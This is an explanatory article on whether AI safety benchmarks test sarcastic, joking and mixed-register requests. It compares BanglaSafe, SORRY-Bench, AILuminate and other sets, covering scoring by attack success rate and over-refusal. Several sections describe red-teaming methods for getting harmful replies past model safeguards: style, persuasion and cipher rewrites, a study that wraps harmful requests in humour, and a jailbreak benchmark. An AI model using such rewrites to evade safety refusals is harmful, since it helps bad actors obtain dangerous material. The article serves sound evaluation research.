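# Sarcasm, Humour and Mixed Registers in AI Safety Benchmarks: What Is Tested, What Is Left Out and Why

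## How safety benchmarks work, and what counts as sarcasm, humour and register

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare how safely language models respond. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a prompt is the text a user sends to a model. Some of the prompts ask for things a model ought to refuse, such as help with a fraud, and others are borderline. The researchers collect the replies and publish the share that are unsafe.

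Most prompts in safety benchmarks are short, literal requests in a single tone. People also write to chatbots sarcastically, jokingly or in officialese, or drop a legal phrase into a casual message. Researchers disagree about whether a model's score on plain requests predicts how it will handle these other ways of writing. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing how benchmarks are scored and what linguists mean by sarcasm, humour and register.

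### From a list of harms to a score

A benchmark starts with a list of harms, and no standard list exists. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how models represent danger internally, uses eight broad categories, ranging from physical injury and self-harm to breaches of privacy, deception and attacks on people for their identity. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) chose 17 for BanglaSafe, their Bengali benchmark, and tied each to a statute or a documented institutional source in Bangladesh. They object to the usual English lists because "money laundering" does not bring to mind *hundi*, the informal transfer networks through which much of it happens there. A harm missing from the list cannot affect the score. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled three widely used English collections, HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and found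 that none of them covered privacy or suicide and self-harm as the industry taxonomy AILuminate defines those categories, so the researchers had to write 30 prompts by hand to cover them.

Researchers next write or generate the seed prompts, the original and usually plain requests from which they can later make styled versions. For BanglaSafe, a native speaker wrote 309 prompts, many of them based on court reports and case files, and a group of AI agents drafted another 570, which native speakers then checked line by line. A language model generated all 520 prompts in AdvBench. Machine-written prompts may be less varied. When the pooling exercise removed near-duplicates and a handful of out-of-scope items, AdvBench lost 160 of its 520 prompts, while StrongREJECT lost only 28 of its 313.

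The researchers then send every prompt to every model under test. Islam and colleagues sent 879 prompts to 18 models, which gave them 15,822 replies to label. They used no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message) and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word each time instead of sampling. They cite earlier work in which changing only such settings moved the safety rates of open models from near zero to over 95% on identical prompts.

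A judge, either a person or a model, labels replies safe or unsafe. Sometimes the judge is a guard model, a classifier built to flag unsafe prompts or replies. Judges make mistakes, and even a perfect judge needs a rule for replies that are only partly harmful. BanglaSafe has a "partial" label for replies that give some harmful information without a working recipe. In that study, 53.6% of all replies were unsafe if partial replies are counted as unsafe, and 14.7% if only fully harmful replies are counted.

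The resulting figure usually goes by the name attack success rate, or ASR, a term from research on deliberate attempts to trick models. It applies just as well when the prompt is ordinary language and nobody is attacking anything:

ASR = unsafe replies ÷ all replies to harmful prompts

Suppose a model answers each of a benchmark's 100 harmful requests once, and the judge marks 14 replies unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is 14%. The researchers then rewrite all 100 requests sarcastically, and the judge marks 20 of the new replies unsafe, so the ASR on the sarcastic version is 20%. The ASR gap, which is the styled rate minus the plain rate, is 6 percentage points.

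Even in this toy case, the reported rate depends on how failures are counted. The model failed on 10% of fraud requests and 30% of privacy requests, so a researcher who gives the two categories equal weight will report 20% for the plain version instead of 14%. Or suppose the tester sends each plain request three times and gets 42 unsafe replies out of 300. The share of unsafe replies is still 14%, but if those 42 came from 30 different requests, then 30% of the requests produced at least one unsafe reply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers state which of these rates they are reporting and what they count as success, which could be a reply that fails to refuse, one that breaks a policy, one that gives useful help, or a task the model demonstrably completed. The right definition can depend on the harm. An insulting message is harmful as it stands, whereas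 instructions for a dangerous activity may need to be correct before they help anyone. An ASR gap is therefore meaningful only when the plain and styled versions went through the same procedure, so researchers can't calculate one by taking a plain rate from one study and a sarcastic rate from another.

The 14% is how often the model misbehaved on 100 chosen prompts, not the chance that it will misbehave with its next user. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail shares like this, often without stating uncertainty. They also found that 81% test only already known risks, typically with fixed prompts.

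A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. The over-refusal rate is the number of harmless requests refused divided by the number sent. JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, pairs its harmful prompts with benign counterparts so that testers can report both rates. Tests of style need both because a model that refuses all kinds of sarcastic requests more often will have a lower ASR on them, which looks like progress even if the model is also refusing people who make sour jokes about their landlords.

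### Sarcasm and irony

The pragmatic style of a request is how a person puts it, including tone, irony, joking and formality, as distinct from what they ask for. Sarcasm is the hardest of these to define. The working definition here is saying something other than what one means, often the opposite, to mock or criticise. Irony is a broader term and can be kind, as in Giora and Attardo's example of calling Shakespeare a little-known writer from Stratford, from their encyclopedia entry *Irony*. They also report that some scholars think irony and sarcasm cannot be clearly separated, and that young Americans now say "sarcasm" for both.

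The classic account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation assume one another to be cooperative and to follow certain maxims, such as not saying what they believe to be false. A speaker can break a maxim so openly that the listener looks for another meaning. In Grice's example, X has betrayed a secret of A's to a business rival, and A remarks to people who know this, "X is a fine friend." The listeners can see that A does not believe it, and that A knows they can see it. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean something closely related, and the most obvious candidate is the contradictory claim that X is no friend at all. The inference starts from the betrayal, so someone who had only the sentence would have no reason to make it.

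Popa-Wyatt (2014) objects that accounts of this kind leave out the mockery, which is most of the point. The main rival theory makes mockery central. Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed that an ironical speaker echoes a thought and shows a dismissive attitude to it. The thought may be something a person just said, something a person might think, or a norm that everyone shares. If a friend who is always late promises to be ready by five, the reply "You're so punctual!" echoes the norm of punctuality while making plain how far the friend falls short of it. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, use this to explain why sarcastic praise is so much more common than sarcastic blame. Speakers can always echo a norm, but sarcastic blame needs a particular person to have expected the worst. The 1998 paper also discusses a mother who looks at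 a filthy bedroom and says that she loves children who keep their rooms clean. She means what she says, yet the remark is plainly ironical, which is a problem for any theory that equates irony with saying the opposite. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, explains a related account, in which the speaker pretends to perform a speech act and expects the audience to see through the pretence.

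Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, point out that the echoic theory requires earlier material to echo and the traditional theory does not. Benchmark prompts usually have no conversation before them, so on the echoic view a sarcastic prompt has to supply its own background or rely on a norm that any reader would know. Grice's version of the traditional theory has a further problem, because many requests are questions and a question cannot be false. Camp, in *Sarcasm in Conversational Action*, keeps the idea of inversion but lets the speaker invert other aspects of meaning besides the literal statement, which allows sarcastic questions such as "How old did you say you were?"

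A benchmark's builders can leave the theoretical dispute open, but they need a rule for labelling, and a rule that looks for opposites will miss the example of the mother in the bedroom doorway. They should also expect doubtful cases, since Sperber and Wilson treat irony as an attitude that comes in degrees, so some remarks will be only partly ironic. Written remarks are harder to judge because the reader can't see the writer's face or hear their voice. Giora and Attardo note that unmarked irony in print risks being taken literally, as happened to Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the 1729 satire that recommends eating the children of the poor.

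### Humour

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little consensus on what humour is, after some 2,500 years of theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* examines three traditional families of theory: humour as a feeling of superiority, as the release of tension, and as a response to incongruity. Linguists have mostly built on incongruity. *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour* (Krikmann, 2006) sets out a version in which the hearer follows the most obvious line of thought until it fails, then finds a second, incompatible one that was there all along.

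The linguist Victor Raskin made this more exact in 1985. He used "script" to mean a bundle of knowledge about something familiar, such as a visit to the doctor. In his theory, a text carries a joke if it is fully or partly compatible with two different, opposed scripts. In his favourite example, a patient with bronchitis asks in a whisper whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back that he is not, and invites the patient in. Whispering fits both a patient's visit and a lover's, but the invitation makes no sense if the man has come to see the doctor, so the hearer switches to the second script.

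Raskin and Salvatore Attardo later extended the idea into the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which describes jokes by further features, including the "logical mechanism" that joins the two scripts. The theory has dominated the field for decades, but Oring (2019), in *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies*, argues that it never adequately defines opposition and overlap, and that the two together are not enough to identify a joke. Scripts are therefore a good way to explain a joke one has already recognised, but an unreliable way to find jokes in a body of text.

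Raskin also held that joking is distinct from ordinary sincere communication, which he called bona fide, and that a hearer who is not expecting a joke tries the sincere reading first. Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, finds that joking gives speakers real protection from liability, but that they remain accountable when the only reasonable reading of their words commits them to a message.

### Register and code-mixing

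Register is the variety of language a speaker chooses for a situation. The linguist Michael Halliday tied it to the subject, the relationship between the people involved and the channel they use, so a person would report a burglary differently to an insurer than in a text to a friend. Registers have no sharp boundaries, but people who know a language well can often label them consistently. Islam and colleagues had two native speakers independently sort 143 prompts by register, on a scale from formal to colloquial to institutional, and the two agreed on 93.7% of them.

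A message in mixed register combines two or more of these varieties, such as legal wording in casual chat. Code-mixing means using two languages within one message. A Spanish-English bilingual might write "how do I get mi vecino to turn it down, no puedo dormir", where the Spanish means "my neighbour" and "I can't sleep". Code-mixing is often a mark of casual register. BanglaSafe uses "Banglish", the blend of Bengali and English that young Bangladeshis use when texting each other, as its colloquial condition.

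### One request in five styles

The neighbour is a convenient harmless case.

| Style | The request | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | How do I get my neighbour to turn his music down at night? | Nothing; this is the seed prompt |
| Sarcastic | My neighbour is so thoughtful, giving the whole street a free concert every night. How do I get him to be a bit less generous? | Praise stands in for complaint, and the words no longer name what the writer wants |
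| Joking | My neighbour's music is so loud at night that my goldfish has learned to dance. How do I get it turned down before he asks for an agent? | A second, absurd script (pet as performer) runs beside the real one |
| Formal | I should be grateful for advice on how a resident may persuade a neighbour to reduce the volume of his music at night. | Vocabulary, grammar and the implied distance between writer and reader |
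| Mixed register | ok so re my right to peaceful enjoyment of the premises lol, how do I get the guy next door to turn his music down at night | Legal phrasing and chat sit in one sentence |

The writer in every row wants the same thing, and roughly the same advice would help, which is to knock on the door in daylight and then try the landlord or the council. But the sarcastic version requires the reader to work out that "less generous" means "quieter". The formal version states the request directly and changes only what a reader might guess about the writer. The joking version also states the request for less noise directly, but the reader has to disregard the goldfish.

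It is also hard to change style without changing content. The mixed version hints at a legal right that the plain one doesn't mention, and a model might reasonably respond to that hint. If someone rewriting a harmful request adds a similar detail, any ASR gap could come from the detail or the tone.

### Requests, texts to classify, and replies

"Testing a model on sarcasm" can refer to three different tests. In a request test, the user's message is written in the style being tested, and the model has to respond to it as it would to any row of the table. BanglaSafe is a request test for register, and its natural measures are ASR and over-refusal.

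In a classification test, the model labels styled text, for example by judging whether a sarcastic note to a neighbour is abusive. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) is one such test. It contains 3,000 written jokes, about 6,000 images and 1,200 short videos, in English and Arabic, with some videos that need no language. Seven volunteers labelled every item safe or harmful, and divided the harmful ones into explicit (the offence is on the surface) and implicit (seeing it takes cultural knowledge), deciding each label by majority. Their guidance defines harm both as demeaning or targeting a person and, more broadly, as touching on sensitive themes that could cause discomfort, so a gentle joke about a funeral might be labelled either safe or harmful. The model is scored on its accuracy and on the share of harmful jokes it catches. This kind of test doesn't produce an attack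 success rate (ASR), because nobody asks the model for anything harmful.

In a reply test, the model writes a reply and a judge assesses it. A user may ask in plain words for a sarcastic note to pin on a neighbour's door, and the judge then decides whether the note is a joke or a threat. The style makes the work harder for both the model and the judge. When the judge is a guard model, it is performing the classification task.

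A model that does well at one of these tasks may not do well at the others. It might label cruel jokes correctly but still write one on request, or answer a sarcastic question sensibly but misread the same sarcasm when classifying a note.

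## Which ways of speaking safety benchmarks include and omit

A safety benchmark can show how a model handles sarcasm only if it includes sarcastic prompts. The nine benchmarks compared here include several widely used English sets and four that deliberately vary their wording. None of the nine includes sarcasm, humour or mixed register by design.

### Nine benchmarks compared

AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT are English collections of harmful requests. XSTest mainly tests over-refusal, with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. AILuminate, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILUMINATE*, is an industry benchmark of 24,000 prompts from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops standard tests for AI.

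The other four benchmarks vary their wording deliberately. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) rewrites each of its plain requests in 20 ways. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) uses eleven tones, such as fearful and flattering. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate rewrites, which turn AILuminate prompts into literary, theological and bureaucratic texts. BanglaSafe varies language and register.

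| Benchmark | Plain | Slang or dialect | Emotional tone | Politeness | Formal or institutional | Literary | Code-mixed | Sarcasm | Humour | Mixed register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| HarmBench | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| StrongREJECT | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| XSTest | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
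| AILuminate | yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| SORRY-Bench | yes | yes | – | – | partly | – | – | – | – | – |
| Panda and Rai's set | yes | – | yes | yes | partly | – | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| BanglaSafe | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |

"Yes" means that the builders include the style on purpose, and "partly" means that they include something close to it. A dash means that the published descriptions don't mention the style, and a question mark means that they don't give enough of a breakdown to tell. The rows for AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest are based on the survey of earlier datasets in Xie and colleagues' paper. Any of these sets could still contain an occasional wry or slangy prompt that nobody labelled as such.

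XSTest's harmless prompts include homonyms and figures of speech, like the earlier example about killing a frozen program. But a person who asks how to kill a program is sincere. XSTest checks whether a model overreacts to an alarming word, which is a different skill from recognising when speakers don't mean what they say.

The question marks for AILuminate reflect how MLCommons commissioned it. Half the prompts imitate naive users asking directly for harmful material. The other half imitate users who know a little about AI safety and may add a misleading context, such as claiming to be a researcher. MLCommons encouraged its suppliers to label prompts for ambiguity and rhetorical style but did not require it. It also keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it prevents outsiders from counting how many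 official prompts are ironic, if any are.

BanglaSafe is marked "partly" under emotional tone because in its casual Bengali prompts the writer asks a friend for help or describes a personal emergency. It is marked "partly" under politeness because Bengali has more and less respectful forms of "you". The casual prompts use the intimate forms, while the institutional ones use the respectful form or avoid direct address. Politeness therefore changes along with register, and its separate effect cannot be measured.

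### SORRY-Bench: 440 requests and 20 rewrites of each

Xie and colleagues wanted to separate what a request is about from how the user phrases it. They drew up 44 categories of potentially unsafe requests, including insults, fraud and unqualified medical advice, and collected ten prompts for each. All 440 base prompts are commands. The guidelines for the nine collectors also required correct grammar and an unambiguously unsafe intention, and excluded prompts that a model could answer safely without refusing.

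With topic and phrasing fixed in this way, the researchers could rewrite the whole set in one style at a time.

| Kind of rewrite | Versions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style (6) | Question, slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role play, misspellings | GPT-4 paraphrased each base prompt after seeing a few examples |
| Persuasion (5) | Logical appeal, evidence, expert endorsement, authority endorsement, misrepresentation | GPT-4 paraphrased each base prompt in the same way |
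| Encoding (4) | ASCII codes, Morse, and the Caesar and Atbash ciphers | The researchers encoded the prompts and decoded the replies before judging them |
| Translation (5) | Simplified Chinese, French, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil | Google Translate translated the prompts, and the researchers had the replies translated back into English |

The rewrites add 8,800 prompts to the original 440. The four kinds of rewrite differ a lot in how much they change the prompt. A question asks for the same thing as a command, but a persuasive version adds an argument or a credential. The ciphers aren't a way of speaking, and the translations change the language while keeping roughly the same tone. Only the six writing styles, and perhaps the persuasive versions, are relevant to pragmatic style as the term is used here.

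None of the 20 rewrites is sarcastic or humorous. At least two of the base prompts ask for comic material, one of them for an insult that could pass as a joke, but they ask in plain words, so only the reply would be humorous. The base prompts could hardly have been sarcastic, because the guidelines called for an unmistakable intention and a sarcastic request often doesn't name what the writer wants.

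Adding a sarcastic version would be technically easy because the scoring already allows for it. The judge compares each reply with the base prompt, which is a plain command, rather than with the rewritten prompt. It only has to decide whether the reply fulfils that command, so it doesn't need to interpret slang or an ironic compliment.

The same scoring, however, does not distinguish misunderstanding from refusal. Under the guideline, human annotators count substantial help as compliance and everything else, including nonsense, as refusal. A model that misread a sarcastic request and answered some other question would therefore get the same mark as one that understood the request and declined. In a pilot study with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models appeared safe by accident because they had misunderstood what the user wanted. A low attack success rate (ASR) on sarcastic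 prompts would be similarly ambiguous unless the researchers also checked whether the model understood them.

### Style as a disguise

Xie and colleagues took five of SORRY-Bench's six writing styles from *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which presents a method for automatically generating varied adversarial prompts. Of that method's ten "attack styles", SORRY-Bench includes slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role play and misspellings. It omits hypotheticals, historical scenarios, emotional manipulation, authority manipulation and word play, which is the closest of the ten to humour.

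Other researchers have reused the list. In November 2026, *DACE*, a method for training models against automated attacks, adopted all ten styles word for word to compare the diversity of its attacks with that of other methods in a shared vocabulary. That is a good reason to reuse a list, but it means that a style missing in 2024 was still missing almost three years later.

The definitions of these styles may help explain the omission. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), which uses a similar list, defines slang as informal language that disguises malicious intent, and technical terms as jargon that confuses or overwhelms the system. These definitions suit researchers searching for attacks, but they leave out people who write in slang because that is how they talk. Researchers listing disguises also have little reason to think of sarcasm, which normally works only if the listener notices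 it.

### The nearest misses

Panda and Rai come closer to everyday speech with eleven styles: angry, curious, desperate, fearful, flattering, compassionate, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. They produced each style in two ways, first by inserting the harmful request into a handwritten template and then by asking GPT-4.1 to rewrite the request more naturally. They report that tone can raise the attack success rate considerably, but they did not test sarcasm or humour.

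The closest style to sarcasm in these benchmarks is passive-aggressive, which overlaps with sarcasm but is not the same. A tenant who writes, "I suppose I'll have to look up the noise rules myself, since nobody here ever answers," is being passive-aggressive and means every word. Someone who writes "Another free concert, how lovely" is being sarcastic, perhaps cheerfully, to amuse a friend who can hear the same music. Results on passive-aggressive prompts therefore can't substitute for results on sarcasm, particularly when the sarcasm is good-humoured.

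The list also leans towards tones a user might direct at the model, such as flattery, scolding, threats and pleading. Sarcasm in a request, by contrast, is often about a third party, such as a neighbour or the council. Whether this difference affects refusals is unknown, but it is another reason not to treat the eleven tones as a representative sample of how people use tone.

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, by contrast, tests styles that few users would ever adopt. Galisai and colleagues built its 7,047 items by rewriting AILuminate prompts in five forms, including a cyberpunk tale, a theological debate, a stream-of-consciousness memoir and dense administrative prose. The benchmark has a "yes" under formal or institutional because of the administrative form. But every form also gives the model the task of interpreting the text. The rewrites have a far higher ASR than the originals,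 and the design doesn't separate the effect of the style from that of the added task.

### Register and local vocabulary

BanglaSafe is the only one of the nine that treats register as a separate variable. Islam and colleagues compared it with 13 earlier resources, eight of them multilingual. By their count, 12 of the 13 do not vary register, and SORRY-Bench does so partly. The comparison needs some care, because researchers presenting a new benchmark tend to choose criteria on which it does well. It also omits Panda and Rai's set and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, both of which include some formal language. Even so, none of the eight multilingual resources varies how formally people write within a single language.

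BanglaSafe has five conditions: direct English, English from a supposed institutional researcher, formal Bengali in newspaper style, casual Banglish, and institutional Bengali. Banglish accounts for 190 of the prompts. BanglaSafe also measures how much Latin script the Bengali prompts contain, as a rough indicator of how much English is mixed in. The median was 2.9% for newspaper style, 7.9% for Banglish and 18.1% for institutional Bengali. The institutional prompts contain more English than the casual ones because they use it for technical terms and the names of organisations. So code-mixing isn't a simple marker of casual speech, at least in Bangladesh.

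Each BanglaSafe prompt belongs to a single register, and the annotators' scale had no level for a message that moves between registers. The design therefore does not include legal wording inside casual chat, although a casual prompt may happen to contain an official term.

Quality checks can also remove mixed language before a benchmark is published. When two native speakers judged whether BanglaSafe prompts were culturally authentic, they agreed on only 51.7% of them. The disagreements clustered on prompts that contained English, which one speaker might reject as impure Bengali and another might recognise as the way people write. Islam and colleagues kept these prompts, whereas a stricter rule would have raised agreement but removed some of the most natural wording in the set.

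They also searched 12 existing open English safety corpora, which together hold 80,587 prompts, for 20 Bengali terms for harms specific to Bangladeshi life. Of the 240 combinations of term and corpus, 239 returned nothing. The only match was "dowry", in a prompt unrelated to Bangladesh. "Methamphetamine" appears 290 times, but *yaba*, the local name for pills that combine it with caffeine, never appears. Bangladesh is mentioned twice, compared with 85 times for India.

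The count is strong evidence that the corpora lack this vocabulary, but weaker evidence about their style. English collections were unlikely to contain many Bengali words, and more than half of the prompts (44,578) come from just one of the 12, PKU-SafeRLHF. Counting nouns also doesn't measure tone, since a corpus could mention *yaba* a thousand times in the same flat commands. The count does show that a large number of prompts doesn't guarantee variety. Islam and colleagues caution that the missing words don't establish why models fail on Bengali requests.

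### Joking requests outside the benchmarks

The absence of humour has at least one exception, but it is an attack study, not a benchmark. In *Bypassing Safety Guardrails in LLMs Using Humor*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) placed existing harmful requests in a joking context and sent them to four open models. The study is a request test that varies humour, so it provides direct evidence on joking requests. But the joking context follows a few fixed patterns, so the study does not provide a standing set of varied jokes for comparing models.

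*Harm or Humor*, the collection of jokes described earlier, has models classify jokes written by people. *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has models rewrite ordinary text as comedy, then scores the result for stereotypes and toxicity.

The nine safety benchmarks in the table appear to include sarcastic or joking requests only rarely. Eight have no category for them in their published descriptions, and the ninth, AILuminate, gives no breakdown. There are hundreds of safety benchmarks, and some of the others may well include such a category.

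### How plain wording passes from one set to the next

Researchers who study style need plain seed prompts, and they often take them from an existing benchmark. Panda and Rai sampled 512 seeds: 200 from HarmBench and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub. Cisneros-Velarde used AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HEx-PHI. Cui and colleagues combined 300 prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench for the part of their study on harmful requests.

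The source collections also contain borrowed prompts. In Xie and colleagues' survey, six earlier sets took at least some of their prompts from existing datasets: HEx-PHI, StrongREJECT, SALAD-Bench, ALERT, FFT and JailbreakBench (half of its prompts). A joking prompt in a 2025 study may therefore contain, word for word, a request that one group wrote, a second selected and a third wrapped in humour.

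Reusing a familiar set of seed prompts lets readers compare studies, but each styled prompt also inherits its seed's topic and level of detail. This matters more for sarcasm than for most styles, because a bare command gives a rewriter little to be sarcastic about. A rewriter who adds context, such as a disappointing friend or a broken promise, changes the content along with the tone, which is the problem described earlier.

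SORRY-Bench shows that plainness can spread even without much copying. Its collectors had a bank of 3,656 prompts from ten earlier datasets and could select from it, modify what they found or write something new. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts are identical to earlier ones. To catch looser borrowing, Xie and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which measures how many words two prompts share:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

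A is the set of words in one prompt and B the set in the other. The top of the fraction is the number of words that appear in both, and the bottom is the number of different words that appear in either. "Tell me how to quieten my neighbour" and "Tell me how to quieten my dog" share six of their eight different words, so their index is 0.75, or 75%. For each of their 440 prompts, the researchers recorded the highest index against any earlier prompt. The average was 44.5%, and 75 prompts scored above 80%.

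Most of the wording in SORRY-Bench is therefore new. But the Jaccard index measures shared vocabulary, and two commands can be equally blunt without sharing a word. The new prompts are plain because the guidelines required commands, a convention carried over from AdvBench, where every prompt is a command.

MLCommons also required new material for AILuminate: suppliers had to write novel prompts, and variants were allowed only if their seeds were novel too. Galisai and colleagues then used these prompts as seeds for their own benchmark, so wording that was new in 2025 was being rewritten by 2026. Among the styled sets, BanglaSafe is the clearest exception to this reuse, because its builders wrote or generated each case from scratch in all five conditions instead of restyling other people's English prompts.

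### What benchmark builders disclose

Gaps in coverage do less damage if the builders describe them. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) came with a statement of which risks they leave out. Users of the other 138 have to work out the gaps themselves. Yu and colleagues recommend a limitations section that lists what a benchmark excludes and the assumptions behind it about how people will use the model.

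They also sorted the benchmarks by the kind of risk each one tests. Most of them, 170 benchmarks or the 81% mentioned earlier, test only known risks. Another 33 test for behaviour that researchers anticipate but do not yet understand well. Five cover problems that are familiar from machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, such as the drop in performance when a model is given data unlike its training data. Only two are designed to find risks that nobody has foreseen.

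The 81% concerns the risks tested, not the wording of the prompts, and a benchmark can test a known risk in 20 different styles, as SORRY-Bench does. Yu and colleagues did not count how many of the 210 use plain language. Still, their figures suggest why an unusual way of speaking might go untested for years. Builders mostly choose a harm they can already name and write prompts to trigger it, which would not lead them to test sarcasm unless they already suspected it caused problems.

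AILuminate is among the more candidly documented benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues published a register of ways in which it could fail, noting which remedies MLCommons had adopted. One entry concerns idioms that the authors do not know, and the remedy is to state the limitation prominently. Another is that real users may write quite differently from the people who wrote the prompts. MLCommons compared the length of its prompts with messages from real chatbot users, and 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. But according to the register, it did not carry out a fuller comparison with prompts from a working system. Ghosh and colleagues say that using recorded conversations would be almost impossible, given users' privacy and the nature of the requests.

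## The case for testing with plain, fixed requests

Builders of standard benchmarks mostly choose plain wording on purpose. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes the forerunner of AILuminate, requires prompts to be short, complete sentences in correct English, with no spelling errors or emoji. The reasons for such rules are largely practical, and several are strong.

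### A first check that is easy to read

A model that fails on blunt requests has a safety problem, however well it handles subtle ones. In *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 requests that almost any chatbot should refuse and sent them to 15 models, with and without a system prompt urging caution. Of the 3,000 replies, 20% were unsafe. Without the system prompt, the worst model failed on 69% of the requests. Plain wording was enough to expose these failures. Vidgen and colleagues think a model that fails such a test would probably fail on more nuanced requests too. They accept that a perfect score shows only that the test found no problem, not that the model would handle nuanced requests safely.

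That limit matters more as models improve. Two of the 15 models, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 (13B), gave no unsafe replies, so the test could not show which was safer. Blunt requests work well for identifying unsafe models, but researchers learn less from them once most models refuse.

Plain wording also makes clear what the user wants. The v0.5 benchmark includes only "clear-cut prompts that do not rely heavily on context". A question about which games teenage boys like could come from a parent buying a present or from a predator, and a judge who sees only the question cannot tell which. Much sarcasm depends on context, like Grice's remark about the fine friend, so the same rule would exclude it.

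The rule made labelling easier for people. Three annotators checked 1,320 of the v0.5 replies, agreed unanimously on 85.4% of them, and said that the clear-cut prompts made the work relatively straightforward. But plain prompts don't guarantee an accurate automatic score. Of 660 replies that LlamaGuard, the guard model used as the judge, had flagged as unsafe, the annotators found that 302 were not.

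### Comparing models, and comparing years

The v0.5 builders wanted standardised prompts "so we can make consistent comparisons across hazard categories, models, and types" of prompt. AILuminate's grading needs this consistency. Ghosh and colleagues explain that most of its five grades depend on a model's ASR divided by that of a reference system, which MLCommons bases on the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference system has an ASR of 4%, a model at 3% gets "Good" (a ratio of 0.75) and a model at 10% gets "Fair" (2.5). If a model were tested with more sarcastic prompts than the reference system, nobody could tell whether the model or the sarcasm explained its grade.

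But this argument only supports giving every model the same prompts, which need not be plain. A set of 12,000 prompts that includes 1,000 sarcastic ones is just as fixed as a set with none. The stronger argument for keeping prompts plain is that a builder who adds sarcasm next year can no longer compare next year's scores with this year's.

Results are difficult to compare over time even without new styles. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to rotate into its official set, and it requires companies to describe results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. It also expects the reference system to improve, so the same ASR could earn a lower grade later.

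A newer test from the same organisation shows how hard it is to compare results when several things change at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how far known tricks for evading safeguards raise a model's ASR. The average rise was 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the 2025 edition. The models, prompts, tricks and judge had all changed between editions, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as direct evidence of better safety. Among the three smaller models in the new edition, the average rise was about 21 points, close to the old figure.

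### Balance and cost

AILuminate's overall grade pools replies from 12 categories of harm, which count equally because each has 1,000 prompts in the official set. Adding prompts in new styles could upset this balance. If writers found three categories easy to joke about and added 1,000 joking prompts to each, those three would make up 40% of the score instead of 25%.

Something similar happened in v0.5. Its builders wrote 725 short descriptions of harmful acts and opinions and inserted them into templates, which produced 43,090 prompts. Some templates varied the group under attack, so hate had 27,250 prompts, or 63% of the total, while suicide and self-harm had 1,810. The builders reduced the effect of this imbalance by scoring each category separately. A benchmark with jokes could do the same, so the risk of imbalance is a reason to add styles carefully but not much of a reason to leave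 them out.

Those 43,090 prompts are also less varied than their number suggests. Ghosh and colleagues list "bulking" as one way a benchmark can fail, meaning that the number of prompts is inflated by making small changes to the same originals. They suggest stating how many originals there are. Ten versions of a question about a noisy neighbour test ten wordings of the same situation.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. The number of replies grows by multiplication:

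replies = requests × versions of each request × models

Testing 13 models on 43,090 prompts for v0.5 produced 560,170 replies. A guard model can label that many, but people can't, and human annotators checked about 0.24% of them. A guard model that labels replies to plain requests accurately may do worse on replies to sarcastic ones, so each new style would need its own human check. Checking five extra styles as thoroughly as v0.5 would mean labelling another 6,600 replies, which comes to 19,800 labels with three annotators per reply. Vidgen and colleagues, who had three people label every reply, call the process labour-intensive and expensive.

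Builders can cut the cost by restyling only some of their requests, and a research group can manage the automated part, as the 8,800 rewrites in SORRY-Bench show. But money and time spent on more versions of each request can't be spent on more requests. Maple and colleagues tested many versions of each request but used only 24 requests per category. With eight models, that gives 192 replies per category before any tricks are applied. The ASR for violent crime on the plain requests was 1.56%, which works out at three unsafe replies, and one more would have raised it by about half a percentage point.

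### How the Jailbreak Benchmark chooses its variations

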